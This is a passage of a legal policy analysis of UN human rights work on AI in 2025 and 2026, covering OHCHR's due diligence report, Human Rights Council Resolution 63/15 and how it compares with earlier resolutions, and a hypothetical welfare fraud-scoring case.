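In general international law, due diligence requires a state to take reasonable steps against harm that it knows about or ought to foresee, but not to prevent every harm. As García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, a commentary for the University of Valladolid, OHCHR traced the idea to two old disputes. One was the Trail Smelter arbitration, over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States. In the other, the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters.

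OHCHR's most important source was a May 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The opinion set out an "enhanced" form of due diligence, which requires states to assess risks comprehensively and in advance, using the best available science, with independent monitoring, transparency and access to a remedy. OHCHR applied this standard to AI.

The "ought to foresee" part matters in practice because researchers have documented biased and mistaken decisions by AI systems for years. A welfare ministry that buys a fraud detector today cannot credibly claim that it did not know such systems can discriminate, even if nobody has tested the one it bought.

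A government could object to this standard because the two older cases concerned harm to other states, and the 2025 opinion is advisory, concerns the climate and comes from a court for the Americas. European and Asian governments have no obligation to follow it. The basic duty would be harder to reject, because states that ratified the two human rights covenants have already agreed to protect the people under their authority. OHCHR therefore has a strong basis for telling states to look for foreseeable harm, but its detailed list of what "enhanced" due diligence requires is more open to dispute.

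### Respect, protect and fulfil

Human rights lawyers divide a state's obligations into duties to respect, protect and fulfil rights, and OHCHR applied each of them to AI.

The duty to **respect** covers the state's own conduct. It applies when a government uses AI in welfare, policing, migration, border control, the courts, national security or the armed forces, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. The duty still applies when the government buys the system from a company. If a tax office's software wrongly accuses people of fraud, the state is responsible.

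The duty to **protect** covers harm by others, so states have to regulate companies along the whole supply chain, including developers, data brokers, computing infrastructure providers and the companies that use the system. OHCHR recommended a "smart mix" of binding rules, supervision and incentives. In higher-risk areas, it wanted regulators to have the power to investigate and to order independent audits. It had already asked for outside audits in 2021, without success in the Council.

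The duty to **fulfil** requires states to take active steps so that people can exercise their rights in practice. For AI, these include paying for regulators with enough staff and technical skill, and setting up procedures for challenging decisions. A right to contest an automated refusal does little to help people if the only body that hears complaints has no one who can examine the software.

OHCHR argued that AI makes these duties more demanding. Three of the reasons García Salamanca lists also appear in OHCHR's 2021 report: AI systems are hard to explain, affect many people at once and need large amounts of personal data. "Agentic" AI, in which several programs act and interact with little supervision, is even harder to explain. OHCHR's other reason was that companies in several countries may supply the data, labelling, chips and computing power for a single product, and no government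 oversees all of them. The badly paid people who label training data can go unprotected as a result.

The harm may also be invisible in any single case. Suppose a program slightly lowers the chance of a housing grant for everyone in one district. No applicant could prove that she lost the grant because of the program, but the effect would show up across ten thousand applications. OHCHR therefore wanted due diligence to cover harm to groups and harm that builds up over time, as well as individual violations.

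### What states should do at each stage

OHCHR wanted states to check AI systems continuously, because a single assessment before launch misses whatever changes later. Arranged by stage, its recommendations come to roughly this:

| Stage | What OHCHR expects of states |
| --- | --- |
| Design and training | Begin a human rights impact assessment that covers the training data; involve affected communities and outside experts |
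| Purchase | Require an independent impact assessment; put transparency, monitoring and accountability into the contract |
| Before use | Publish the assessment; list public-sector systems in a public register; do without the system if serious risks remain |
| During use | Monitor results in real conditions; allow independent audits; keep meaningful human oversight |
| After a decision or harm | Let people contest the decision, have a person review it and obtain a remedy; stop excessive trade-secret claims from blocking their case |

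Purchasing is currently the weakest stage. OHCHR found that many countries place a general duty on public authorities to assess their effects on human rights, but have no binding standards for buying AI from private companies. It agreed with the Working Group on this and made similar proposals. Its proposed register would cover only the public sector, which is more realistic than registering every company's software.

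The recommendation on trade secrets addresses an old dispute. David Kaye suggested in 2018 that companies could show their code to a regulator in confidence, whereas OHCHR was concerned with people who have already been harmed and cannot get the evidence they need for a claim.

OHCHR also described public participation in AI policy as an obligation under Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. This basis is narrow because Article 25 gives the right to take part in public affairs only to citizens, and many of the people whom border and asylum systems assess are citizens of other countries.

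### When a state should do without AI

The most far-reaching part of the report is its use of the precautionary principle from environmental law, which holds that scientific uncertainty about a serious danger does not justify inaction. OHCHR concluded that states may have to refrain from using an AI system, or prohibit certain uses, if they cannot adequately assess or reduce the risks. It said this is most likely in law enforcement, border management, migration, welfare and military uses.

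This is more useful than the moratorium on "high-risk" systems that OHCHR recommended in 2021, because it gives officials a test they can apply. For example, a police force might want to buy crime-prediction software from a supplier that cites trade secrets and refuses to let anyone test it for bias. In 2021 the argument would have been about whether the software counted as high-risk. Under the 2026 standard, the police should not use it because they cannot assess the risk. In García Salamanca's reading, the state has to show that a system is safe before using it, and people do not have to wait until they can prove harm.

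Officials could still abuse the test, because the government that wants a system usually decides whether its own safeguards are adequate, and few governments will find them inadequate. Independent assessment and publication would help, but both depend on the same government accepting the recommendations.

OHCHR's critics could fairly object that precaution also creates a problem for poorer countries. A state with few technical experts will often be unable to assess an AI system properly, so under OHCHR's advice it should do without AI in welfare and policing while richer states go ahead. The Assembly's American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 were meant to narrow that gap. OHCHR's answer was to invest in technical capacity and increase international cooperation, which is sensible but slow and expensive. In the meantime, I think the case for precaution is stronger, because being wrongly refused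 benefits by a system nobody understood harms a person no less in a poor country than in a rich one.

OHCHR addressed military AI, which the Scientific Panel could not do. It asked armies to assess the effects of such systems on human rights and to give up those whose risks they cannot reduce. These requests added some detail to the Assembly's statement in Resolution 79/239 that human rights law applies to military AI.

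García Salamanca points out that OHCHR did not say how anyone could hold an unwilling state to these duties, and ended by offering its own advisory services. The Council had asked for a study of the law, so proposing a new compliance body would have been outside the assignment. National courts may matter more for enforcement. A judge deciding whether a ministry was negligent can use the report as a guide to what a careful government would have done, though she is not obliged to.

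### The Council's session of June and July 2026

AI came up repeatedly at the session where OHCHR submitted its report. On 17 June Irene Khan, Kaye's successor as Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, presented her final report, on governing the digital sphere in the age of AI. She warned about the rapid spread of AI and surveillance technology and about the growing concentration of power, according to *Freedom of Expression in the Digital Sphere* (Dolgoff, 2026). At the end of the session the Council appointed Leopoldo Maldonado Gutierrez of Mexico to succeed her, the Universal Rights Group reported.

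A week later the Council debated AI again, with the Working Group on discrimination against women and girls. Most speakers agreed that the rules for AI should be accountable, transparent, inclusive and non-discriminatory, according to Mullen (2026), in *The Working Group on the Discrimination of Women and Girls*. Hardly any government would object to those principles, so their agreement is little evidence of what governments would accept in practice.

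On 6 July the Council adopted, without a vote, two resolutions that deal with AI and speech. One (draft A/HRC/62/L.9) is about disinformation. The other (draft A/HRC/62/L.12/Rev.1) is the Council's regular resolution on freedom of opinion and expression, which Canada and a core group presented, according to EEAS's *HRC62*.

Forty states, 34 of them European, sponsored the draft of the UN Human Rights Council's *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (2026). In the preamble, the Council expresses concern that generative AI makes it faster and easier to spread false information, and acknowledges that AI can also help people respond to it. In the numbered paragraphs, it encourages states to develop ways of showing where content comes from, such as watermarks or labels on AI-generated material. The language on companies is very soft, as the Council "invites" states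 to "encourage" them to review how their algorithms amplify disinformation.

Paragraph 11 is much firmer. It repeats the "refrain from or cease" clause from the American-led Assembly resolution of March 2024, omitting only the special mention of people in vulnerable situations.

The paragraph refers to AI systems in general, so a lawyer could quote it in a case about facial recognition. The government's lawyers would reply that states accepted it in a resolution about disinformation and had only that in mind. The general wording supports the broader reading. But a clause on AI attracts less attention in a resolution on another subject than in one about AI, and states may feel less bound by it.

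In the free-expression resolution, the Council stressed that AI applications should not be "developed or used" if they cannot operate consistently with human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution Urges Governments*. By adding development, the Council closed, at least on paper, the gap the Assembly's clause had left for companies that build and export unlawful systems. The Council also urged AI developers to conduct human rights due diligence.

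The disinformation and free-expression resolutions differ slightly on when a state may restrict speech. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression* lists legality, necessity and proportionality as the conditions in the disinformation resolution, but the resolution's preamble names only the first two. Proportionality should stop a government from jailing someone over a minor falsehood. The free-expression resolution includes it, so a government that relied on the omission would have a poor argument.

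The Universal Rights Group thought the session showed a wider problem, in which sponsors of resolutions increasingly compete for "strong language" and have no plan for changing anything in practice. That fairly describes the "refrain from or cease" clause, which states keep repeating without asking anyone to find out which systems it covers. Repetition does have some value, since it makes the clause harder to drop from the next text. The Council also took a more practical step by renewing the Working Group on business and human rights for three years (UN Geneva, *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-Second Regular Session after Adopting 28 Resolutions*, 2026).

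Each of the two resolutions on speech also requests a study from OHCHR, one on how people use AI to spread disinformation and the other on new threats to free expression, including the misuse of AI and the laws that governments pass in response. Both studies are due at the Council's 67th session, in early 2028, and OHCHR must consult the same Special Rapporteur for each. A year before it adopted these resolutions, the Council had set out in Resolution 59/11 to reduce this kind of overlap.

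## October 2026: how Resolution 63/15 was adopted and what it says

The number of delegations that mentioned AI in the General Assembly's general debate, the annual round of speeches by national leaders, rose from five in 2022 to 128 of 194 in September 2026. The Assembly's President, Khalilur Rahman, gave these figures when he closed the debate on 28 September, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). He added that fewer delegations had spoken about climate change or human rights.

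Rahman said that many leaders had presented AI as a question of governance, and that its governance must be "attentive to the needs of developing countries". The states drafting Resolution 63/15 in Geneva had a similar priority. The debate probably had little influence on the resolution's wording, because it ended four days after the Council's deadline for drafts.

### Türk's call for red lines

When the Council's session opened on 7 September, Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and to set up independent verification of AI safety, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Red lines are limits that nobody may cross, whatever the benefits.

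Türk wanted the governments that host AI companies, and those involved in the companies' supply chains, to agree on common limits. Only a few countries are home to leading AI developers or make the most advanced chips, so an agreement among them could cover much of the industry even if most UN members stayed out. He also said he would write to AI companies in the coming days, urging them to do whatever they could immediately to reduce the risks from increasingly powerful systems.

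Red lines are hard to enforce without verification. Suppose governments agree to ban the release of chatbots that produce sexual images of children. A company can say its own tests found no such images, but a regulator can confirm this only by testing the chatbot too, preferably before its release. The Scientific Panel had reported in July that even government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share.

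Türk's office had called for bans before, but its 2021 recommendations mainly covered government and company uses of AI, such as scoring citizens or scanning faces in public. In September 2026 he was also concerned with how powerful the systems were becoming. He could only appeal to governments and companies because he has no authority over them.

### A second core group takes up AI

On 24 August, two weeks before the session, Bangladesh told the Council that it would present a draft resolution on AI with Egypt, Nepal and other states. Its representative described the benefits of AI and then the risks, particularly where AI systems make or influence decisions about individuals. The aim was to consider how established human rights principles could remain effective as the technology spread. Bangladesh also wanted the text to cover international cooperation, capacity-building and participation,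 according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Organizational meeting of the sixty-third session of the Human Rights Council*.

Bangladesh promised not to "duplicate existing processes or to create parallel mechanisms". This reassurance made sense because another core group, which includes South Korea, had led the Council's new-technologies resolutions since 2019. At the same meeting, South Korea announced that this group would make a joint statement on the human rights implications of new technologies, including AI. The group would also use it to call for coherence across the Council's work and effective use of existing processes and resources.

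South Korea's representative did not mention the Bangladeshi draft, so this was at most an indirect warning against a second series of resolutions on much the same subject. She also encouraged states to attend the meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society that the Council had requested in Resolution 59/11. She expected it to take place between the autumn session and the next one. Arete News wrote that the states bringing AI initiatives to the Council had "competing proposals".

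The UN's financial crisis was another reason for restraint. Awa Dabo, the Deputy High Commissioner, told the August meeting that OHCHR's approved regular budget for 2026 was $221.19 million, about 10 per cent less than in 2025, and that the office had received around 80 per cent of its allotment. The money was arriving in instalments, which made long-term planning difficult, and hiring restrictions kept it from filling new posts. The office had been unable to organise that month's session of the Advisory Committee.

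Several states therefore offered to ask for less. Indonesia said that its draft on child nutrition would need no additional budget. South Korea and three other states put off the next version of their resolution on local government until September 2027. The Secretary-General had also published a review in July that found duplication and weak coordination in how UN bodies create and carry out mandates.

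In these conditions, a proposal for a new Special Rapporteur on AI would have faced objections about cost and overlap. Bangladesh's promise ruled out such a post but still allowed requests to existing bodies, such as asking OHCHR for a report.

### Adoption on 6 October

The draft came from a core group of eight states: Algeria, Austria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal. This list comes from *UN adopts Bangladesh-led resolution on AI* (title translated from Bengali), a report by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026) based on a press release from Bangladesh's mission in Geneva. Bangladesh initiated the text and led the group. Velez credits Bangladesh and other states of the Global South, but two of the eight, Austria and Greece, are members of the European Union. Austria also belongs to the core group for the new-technologies resolutions.

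They had only 17 days to negotiate in Geneva, between the opening of the session on 7 September and the deadline for drafts on 24 September. When time is short, it is easier to use wording that states have accepted before, because each new phrase has to be explained and diplomats may have to consult their governments about it.

The Council adopted the resolution without a vote on 6 October, the day before the session ended. Bangladesh's mission called this an "important milestone" and described the text as balanced, forward-looking and centred on human rights. bdnews24.com reported that the adoption was unanimous, but adoption without a vote does not show that every member supported the text. Neither bdnews24.com nor Yuval Shany, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI, mentions an amendment or a disassociation. This is weak evidence that there were none, since a lead sponsor has little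 reason to report other states' reservations in a press release.

Shany counted 13 co-sponsors from four of the UN's five regional groups. The core group's members come from four regional groups: Africa, Asia and the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and others. If his count includes the core group, no Eastern European state was a co-sponsor.

Thirteen sponsors is few compared with the 40 that Resolution 59/11 had on submission in 2025. Bangladesh's group was new to the subject and had less time to gather support, so the low number does not necessarily mean that other states disliked the text. More could still join after the session.

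*The impact of AI on human rights* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Switzerland led two resolutions on transitional justice, which deals with abuses after a war or dictatorship, and that the Swiss government said AI could make a major difference in this field.

### The sources and benefits in the preamble

The resolution has a long preamble and 23 operative paragraphs. Shany summarises the preamble in three parts, which cover earlier UN work, the effects of AI, and principles for dealing with those effects.

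The first part of the resolution refers to the two human rights covenants and to several non-binding texts: the UN Guiding Principles, the Global Digital Compact, the Council's earlier resolutions and UNESCO's recommendations. It also cites the Scientific Panel's preliminary report and mentions the Global Dialogue and the work of OHCHR, the Advisory Committee and the special procedures.

By citing the Panel, the Council connected its work to a body in which it has no formal role. A delegate in Geneva who wants to discuss AI and elections can now point out that the Council has already acknowledged the Panel's report. But citing the report in a preamble does not mean the Council endorses every finding in it.

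The second part begins with the ways AI can help people in health, education, research, access to information and development. The Council also recognised that AI can improve the capacity to deliver services on a large scale and create economic and social opportunities. These benefits also have a basis in human rights law. For example, software that helps a clinic with no specialist detect a disease earlier supports the right to health.

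### Rights at risk

The preamble then covers a wide range of possible harms. Shany says it mentions the rights at risk "explicitly or implicitly", so some of the labels in his summary may be his own. Most of the subjects he lists correspond to articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) or the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR), which courts in some countries can apply directly.

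| Subject in the preamble | Main protection in the two covenants |
| --- | --- |
| Non-discrimination, including in profiling | ICCPR, articles 2 and 26; ICESCR, article 2 |
| Privacy | ICCPR, article 17 |
| Opinion and expression, including access to information | ICCPR, article 19 |
| Participation in public affairs | ICCPR, article 25 |
| Freedom from violence and harm | ICCPR, articles 6, 7 and 9, on life, ill-treatment and personal security |
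| Decent labour standards | ICESCR, article 7 |
| Cultural diversity and languages | ICCPR, article 27; ICESCR, article 15 |
| A clean, healthy and sustainable environment | No article in either covenant names this right |

The last subject, the environment, has the weakest basis in the covenants. The Council recognised a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment in 2021, and the Assembly followed in 2022, but neither resolution is a treaty. ISHR confirms that the new text recognises that AI systems can harm people's enjoyment of this right. Data centres use electricity and often water, and making chips requires minerals. An AI system can therefore harm people who live near a data centre or a mine, even if they never use it and it never processes their data.

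The Council was also concerned about "low-resources languages", which have too little digital text or too few recordings for developers to train good models. A benefits office might replace its telephone staff with a chatbot that works well in the national language but misunderstands speakers of a minority language. Those speakers could lose money they are entitled to, even though nobody intended to exclude them. If schools and public offices also rely on such systems, people have another reason to stop using the language, which is presumably why the preamble also mentions cultural diversity.

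The preamble emphasises people in vulnerable or marginalised situations, especially children and victims of racism. States that have joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child or the convention against racial discrimination have duties to these groups beyond those in the two covenants.

### Unequal access and concentrated wealth

Digital divides within and between countries are another major concern of the preamble. According to ISHR, the resolution acknowledges that countries and populations have adopted AI unevenly, and that the development of AI and the wealth it creates are highly concentrated. Velez describes a firmer message, that technical capacities must not be concentrated among a few actors. Under the wording ISHR describes, a state can agree that wealth is concentrated without accepting any duty to spread it.

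Concentration among AI suppliers affects human rights. If only two companies sell software that can process asylum claims in the languages a government needs, the government has little power to demand tests for bias and may have to accept a contract that keeps the results secret. A government with its own engineers or more suppliers can insist on better terms.

In the preamble, the Council proposes capacity development, knowledge-sharing, technology transfer and access to open models. The stated goal is the "full, equal and meaningful participation" of developing countries in discussions and processes on AI.

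Open models are those that outsiders can download and run on their own computers. A health ministry could keep patient records inside the country by running such a model there, and could train the model further on local languages. It could also test the model for bias without asking the developer's permission. But it would still need computing power and skilled staff, which many poorer countries lack.

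Openness also makes some human rights safeguards harder to apply. Once thousands of people have copied a model, its developer cannot withdraw it or see how they use it. Someone can remove its safety features and use it to make sexualised images of classmates. Due diligence is supposed to continue after release, but for an open model much of it has to be done before release or by the people and organisations that run the copies. Supporting both openness and continuous checks is reasonable, but a government that promotes open models has to decide who will do the checks after release.

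### Human agency, oversight and due diligence

In the final part of the preamble, the Council says that human dignity and human agency "should remain central" to AI, from its design to its governance. Human agency means people's ability to make their own choices and act on them. It is broader than human oversight, which concerns control over a particular system. For example, a recommendation system may steer millions of users towards choices they would not otherwise have made, even if a trained employee supervises it carefully.

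The Council also wanted to promote transparency, explainability, accountability, accessibility, appropriate safeguards, "meaningful human oversight" and effective remedies. These depend on one another. For example, explaining a decision to someone does little good if nobody has the authority to change it.

The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude token supervision. Governments could use Türk's definition of oversight, which he gave at the Global Dialogue in July, as a checklist for applying the phrase.

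The preamble calls for human rights due diligence and impact assessments to help states and businesses find and address the harmful effects of AI. An impact assessment is one step in due diligence and examines the likely effects of a particular system or decision. For example, a city would assess facial recognition cameras before buying them, then keep checking how the police use them. The Council also stressed that many groups should take part in discussions about AI.

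### The first operative paragraphs

The Council begins the numbered paragraphs by reaffirming that AI can both help and harm human rights. It then affirms that international law applies to the design, development, deployment, use and governance of AI. In Shany's wording, this law "may include" human rights law (including principles on business and human rights), international humanitarian law and the principles of the UN Charter.

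International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires armed forces to distinguish between soldiers and civilians when they choose targets, for example. The resolution's reference to it suggests that the Council also had military systems in mind, since a resolution only about civilian AI would hardly need to mention it. If an army uses AI to decide whom to detain in occupied territory, its lawyers need to consider both humanitarian law and human rights law.

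For companies, the affirmation changes less, because mentioning business principles alongside international law does not make the UN Guiding Principles binding.

The Council next says that states should consider the effects of AI on human rights when they develop their own rules, and take appropriate measures against the harmful effects. The first request is easy to meet, because a government can consider the effects of a surveillance system and still buy it. The second requires action, but the word "appropriate" lets each government decide how much. A parliament drafting a law on automated tax checks might think a complaints office is enough, while people wrongly accused by the checks might want a ban on fully automated penalties.

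Measures to govern AI should also take account of different national contexts and capacities. This is fair to a country whose regulator has three employees and cannot audit every system in use. But a rich government could also cite its national context to justify weak rules on policing. Citing national context is easier to defend when a state is explaining how it will protect a right with the staff and money it has than when it is denying that protection.

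States should also promote other countries' participation in regulating AI. People in most countries use models that companies develop abroad, under rules their own governments had no part in writing. If the developer's home country weakens its safety requirements, users elsewhere bear some of the risk. Consultation would let their governments object to such a change but not veto it.

The measures should also ensure access to information about AI systems. An applicant, for example, needs to know that software assessed her and what information it used. A regulator needs more, such as test results and records of past failures.

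## What Resolution 63/15 adds to earlier texts and what it leaves out

### In what sense it is the first

In 2023 AFP called Resolution 53/29 the Council's "first look" at AI. Three years later Velez called Resolution 63/15 the "first resolution ever" to focus on AI's specific effects on human rights. Both descriptions can be true, because only part of 53/29 is about AI. According to Global Partners Digital (2023), the core group "chose to focus" on AI when it renewed the new-technologies series. One long paragraph of the resolution's nine numbered paragraphs is entirely about AI, but five do not mention it, and the other three list it after the word "including" as one example of a digital technology.

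Resolution 63/15 has 23 numbered paragraphs. Yuval Shany, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI, describes it most exactly, as the Council's first "detailed" resolution dedicated only to AI's effects on human rights. The General Assembly had already adopted a resolution on AI alone in March 2024 and three more by August 2025. The Council had also listed in resolution 53/29 what human rights require of AI, so much of 63/15 is familiar.

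A separate resolution on AI still has practical value. Governments cannot say they accepted its wording with another subject in mind, as they can with the clause on unlawful AI in the July 2026 resolution on disinformation.

Countries may also be competing to lead on the subject. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *UN Human Rights Council Adopts ROK-led Resolution* (2025) that the country "laid the foundation" for human rights norms in this field with Resolution 59/11. Bangladesh's group can now say it produced the first text on AI alone.

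### Four resolutions compared

The earlier texts most similar to 63/15 are Council resolutions 53/29 and 59/11 and General Assembly resolution 78/265, which the United States led. The entries below for 53/29 and 78/265 follow the wording of the resolutions. The entries for 59/11 are based on states' statements at its adoption and OHCHR's later work, and those for 63/15 on Shany, Velez, Bangladesh's statement to the Council in August 2026 and the civil society statement that ISHR published. A dash means that the subject does not appear in these accounts, which is weaker evidence of an omission than its absence from the full text.

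| Subject | 53/29 (Council, 2023) | 78/265 (Assembly, 2024) | 59/11 (Council, 2025) | 63/15 (Council, 2026) | Change in 63/15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military AI | Neither named nor excluded | Limited to "the non-military domain" | OHCHR's follow-up study covers it | Law of armed conflict applies to AI | Stronger |
| Unlawful systems | "Unacceptable risk", in the preamble | "Refrain from or cease" using them | Refrain from using them | Opening paragraphs: appropriate measures against harm | Opening paragraphs weaker than 78/265 and 59/11 |
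| Due diligence | In a numbered paragraph, with no addressee | Impact assessments; companies to follow the UN Guiding Principles | OHCHR to study what states and companies must do | In the preamble, for states and businesses | Repeated, in a weaker place |
| Remedy | "Effective remedies", in a numbered paragraph | "Effective redress", where appropriate | — | "Effective remedies", in the preamble | Repeated, in a weaker place |
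| Surveillance | Tracking and facial recognition, in the preamble | Privacy only | — | Privacy and profiling | Probably weaker |
| Environment | AI can help protect it | Harm from "improper or malicious" AI | — | AI can harm the right to a healthy environment | New |
| Labour | Not covered | Effects on "labour markets" | — | Decent labour standards | New for the Council |
| Concentration of capacity | Digital divides | Digital divides; more competition | — | Development and wealth are highly concentrated | New |
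| Languages | Discrimination by language | "Multilingualism" in training data | — | "Low-resources languages" | New emphasis, weaker form than 78/265 |
| Open models | Not covered | Research into benefits and risks | — | Access to open models | Stronger |
| Follow-up | Two OHCHR reports and more advice | No new report | OHCHR study and meetings | Sponsors promised no "parallel mechanisms" | Still relies on existing bodies |

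The dashes for 59/11 need some care because the draft updates an older resolution and may well contain passages from 2023. In the UN Human Rights Council's text, the draft's first four paragraphs match those of 53/29 almost word for word.

### Armies and unlawful systems

Resolution 63/15 refers to the law of armed conflict, while 53/29 mentions only human rights law and the UN Charter. The General Assembly had already affirmed in Resolution 79/239 that all three apply to military AI, but that resolution leaves out civilian systems. The Council has now affirmed this in a resolution that covers both military and civilian AI. A government that transfers border cameras from the police to the army can no longer argue that the transfer puts them under a different resolution.

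It is also unclear whether the non-military limit in 78/265 covers the whole resolution. The UN General Assembly attached it to the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The paragraph on unlawful systems has to use the broader phrase "artificial intelligence systems", since a system that violates human rights cannot meet the Assembly's definition of trustworthy. A lawyer could therefore argue that the call to stop using unlawful AI has always applied to armies. Most readers take the limit to cover the whole resolution, as an army certainly would, but 63/15 gives the lawyer's argument some support.

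The opening paragraphs of 63/15 are milder than 78/265 and 59/11 on AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. According to Shany's summary, they ask states only to take appropriate measures against harm, whereas 78/265 calls on governments to stop using such systems and 59/11 contains a similar call.

### Due diligence as help or as a duty

In Resolution 63/15, the Council moved due diligence from a numbered paragraph to the preamble. This changes little, because the Council only "highlights" due diligence in 53/29. The General Assembly did not use the term in 78/265, but it encouraged states to invest in safeguards, including "risk and impact assessments".

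The more important question is whether states must carry out due diligence. Shany summarises the preamble of 63/15 as calling for due diligence to "assist" states and businesses in finding and dealing with harm. Three months before the deadline for drafts, OHCHR had concluded that existing law already requires states to carry it out.

A government can accept the preamble's wording and still reject OHCHR's view of the law. The drafters may have had too little time, since many foreign ministries would want their lawyers to study OHCHR's argument before agreeing to it.

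### Environment, work and concentration

The wording on the environment is the clearest addition. In 53/29, the UN Human Rights Council mentioned the environment only as something AI could help protect. In 78/265, the General Assembly recognised that "improper or malicious" design and use of AI could undermine sustainable development, including its environmental side. A data centre that lowers a town's water table while processing ordinary queries does not fit that description well. According to the civil society statement published by ISHR, 63/15 recognises that AI systems can harm people's right to a healthy environment. The statement does not limit this recognition to improper or malicious design and use.

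The Assembly's resolution 78/265 dealt mainly with people whose jobs change or disappear because of AI. It encouraged research into AI's effects on "labour markets", support for affected workers and training, especially in developing countries. In 63/15 the Council included decent labour standards among the things at risk, which also covers people who still have jobs. Their working conditions can be poor even if employment is rising, as when software sets an exhausting pace for a warehouse worker, or someone earns a few cents for each violent image they label. However, the Council's mention of labour standards is in the preamble, and the Assembly offered more practical suggestions.

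Another new subject is concentration, which is about who owns and controls a technology. Digital divides, which appear in all the earlier UN texts on AI, are about who can use it. A country could narrow its divide by buying every school a subscription to a foreign chatbot, but this would make the market more concentrated. The UN General Assembly came close to the subject in 78/265 when it encouraged states to promote competition and help small businesses, but it did not describe the existing market as concentrated. According to the civil society statement, the Council did describe it that way.

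The Assembly's and the Council's provisions on languages complement each other. The Assembly encouraged developers and others to take account of multilingualism in training data, particularly for large language models, and the Council identified which languages are underrepresented. In 53/29, the Council had treated language as a possible ground for discrimination. That was useful to someone whose application a program rejects because of her accent, but less useful to someone whose language the program cannot process at all.

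The Council went further than the Assembly on open models. In 78/265, the Assembly encouraged research to "understand, balance and address" the benefits and risks of AI for development, and gave open-source systems as an example. The preamble of 63/15 includes access to open models as one means of giving developing countries a full part in discussions about AI. This position is more useful to a ministry with little money. It is also less cautious, since Shany's summary of the preamble mentions access to open models but no risks from them.

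### A welfare claimant wrongly flagged for fraud

Suppose a welfare ministry buys software from a foreign company that gives every claimant a fraud score. If the score is high, payments stop until a caseworker reviews the file. The company treats its formula as a trade secret. The software flags a cleaner with two part-time jobs because her income changes from month to month. She reported all of it correctly, but she goes two months without benefits.

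In Resolution 53/29, the UN Human Rights Council wanted "particular attention" given to several matters that apply to her case. The ministry should have a framework for assessing effects on human rights, keep humans in control and provide remedies. The training data should have been audited for bias. The Council also named "economically disadvantaged persons" among those at greater risk, a group that includes most welfare claimants.

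The cleaner could also ask for an adequate explanation. The Council used the term "artificial intelligence-supported decisions", so the ministry could not avoid this by pointing out that a caseworker makes the final decision. But it could answer that the Council was only highlighting good practice and did not ask any particular government to act.

The vendor's responsibilities come from the UN Guiding Principles. The Council wrote in the preamble that they include taking part "in good faith" in court cases and other complaint procedures. The cleaner's lawyer could quote this if the vendor refused to show a judge anything about the formula. The vendor would reply that protecting a trade secret is not bad faith, and the resolution does not settle who is right.

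**Resolution 78/265** has the most practical wording for her case. In it, the UN General Assembly encouraged states to provide "notice and explanation" when AI makes or supports decisions, and to promote human oversight, such as review of automated decisions or redress. The ministry should therefore have told her about the software, explained the flag and let someone review it. The Assembly also listed procurement as a stage of the AI life cycle, so the ministry cannot treat everything before the system's launch as the vendor's responsibility.

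The wording could cause her trouble in two places. The notice and explanation are for decisions affecting "end-users", and the ministry could argue that its caseworkers are the end-users. The redress is for people harmed by "automated decisions", and the ministry could argue that a caseworker made this one. Neither argument is persuasive, because the paragraph is plainly meant to help people in her position, but a government lawyer with a weak case might try both.

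The Assembly also encouraged ways for users and outsiders to report faults after a system launches. A welfare advice centre that had seen forty cleaners with the same problem could report it this way, and its report would be much better evidence than one woman's complaint.

Her lawyer could go further and cite the call to "refrain from or cease" using unlawful systems. That call applies only to systems that are impossible to operate lawfully or that pose "undue risks", so one mistake would not be enough. A court judgment against a similar system, such as the Dutch judgment that OHCHR cited in 2021, would help a great deal. The call covers only the use of systems, so the request to act in line with the UN Guiding Principles is more relevant to the vendor.

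Resolution 59/11 supports the same demand that the ministry stop using the software if it cannot operate lawfully. It also led to OHCHR's due diligence study, which treats welfare as a high-risk area, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. The cleaner can cite the study's advice on independent assessment before purchase and on contesting decisions. But states did not adopt the study's conclusions by requesting it, since it had not yet been written.

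Resolution 63/15 is less specific about individual decisions. As Shany reports it, the ministry should take appropriate measures against harm, and the government should ensure access to information about AI systems. The cleaner could cite the request for access to information to ask what data the software used and how often it was wrong. The preamble adds "meaningful human oversight" and access to remedies, and it calls for due diligence and impact assessments by states and by businesses, including the vendor.

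The resolution helps her mainly through its connection to economic and social rights. Fraud-detection cases, including the Dutch one, have often been about privacy. The preamble refers to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which protects social security. The Council also mentioned discriminatory profiling and people in vulnerable situations. These references help her lawyer argue that stopping payments because of a score interferes with her right to social security, even if the ministry handled her data correctly.

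In court, she would start with national law on welfare decisions and data protection, then turn to the two covenants if her country has ratified them and its courts apply them. She would quote the resolutions after these, using 78/265 for notice and review, 53/29 for the audit of training data, and 63/15 for the link to social security.

She would still find it hard to prove how the software reached its score unless her country had shifted the burden of proof, as the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights has advised.

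### How lawyers and campaigners judged the resolution

Shany calls 63/15 "a welcome development" that "falls short in several ways". He sees it as a sign that states are increasingly interested in specifying human rights standards for AI. The day before its adoption, his institute in Oxford held its first summit on AI and human rights, where prominent speakers wanted human rights to play a larger part in AI governance. Some of the wording he summarises is weak by that standard. States are to "consider" effects on rights, and their measures should take account of national contexts and capacities.

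The resolution also looks modest compared with Türk's September call for red lines and independent verification, which Arete News reported. Shany's summary of the preamble mentions neither measure.

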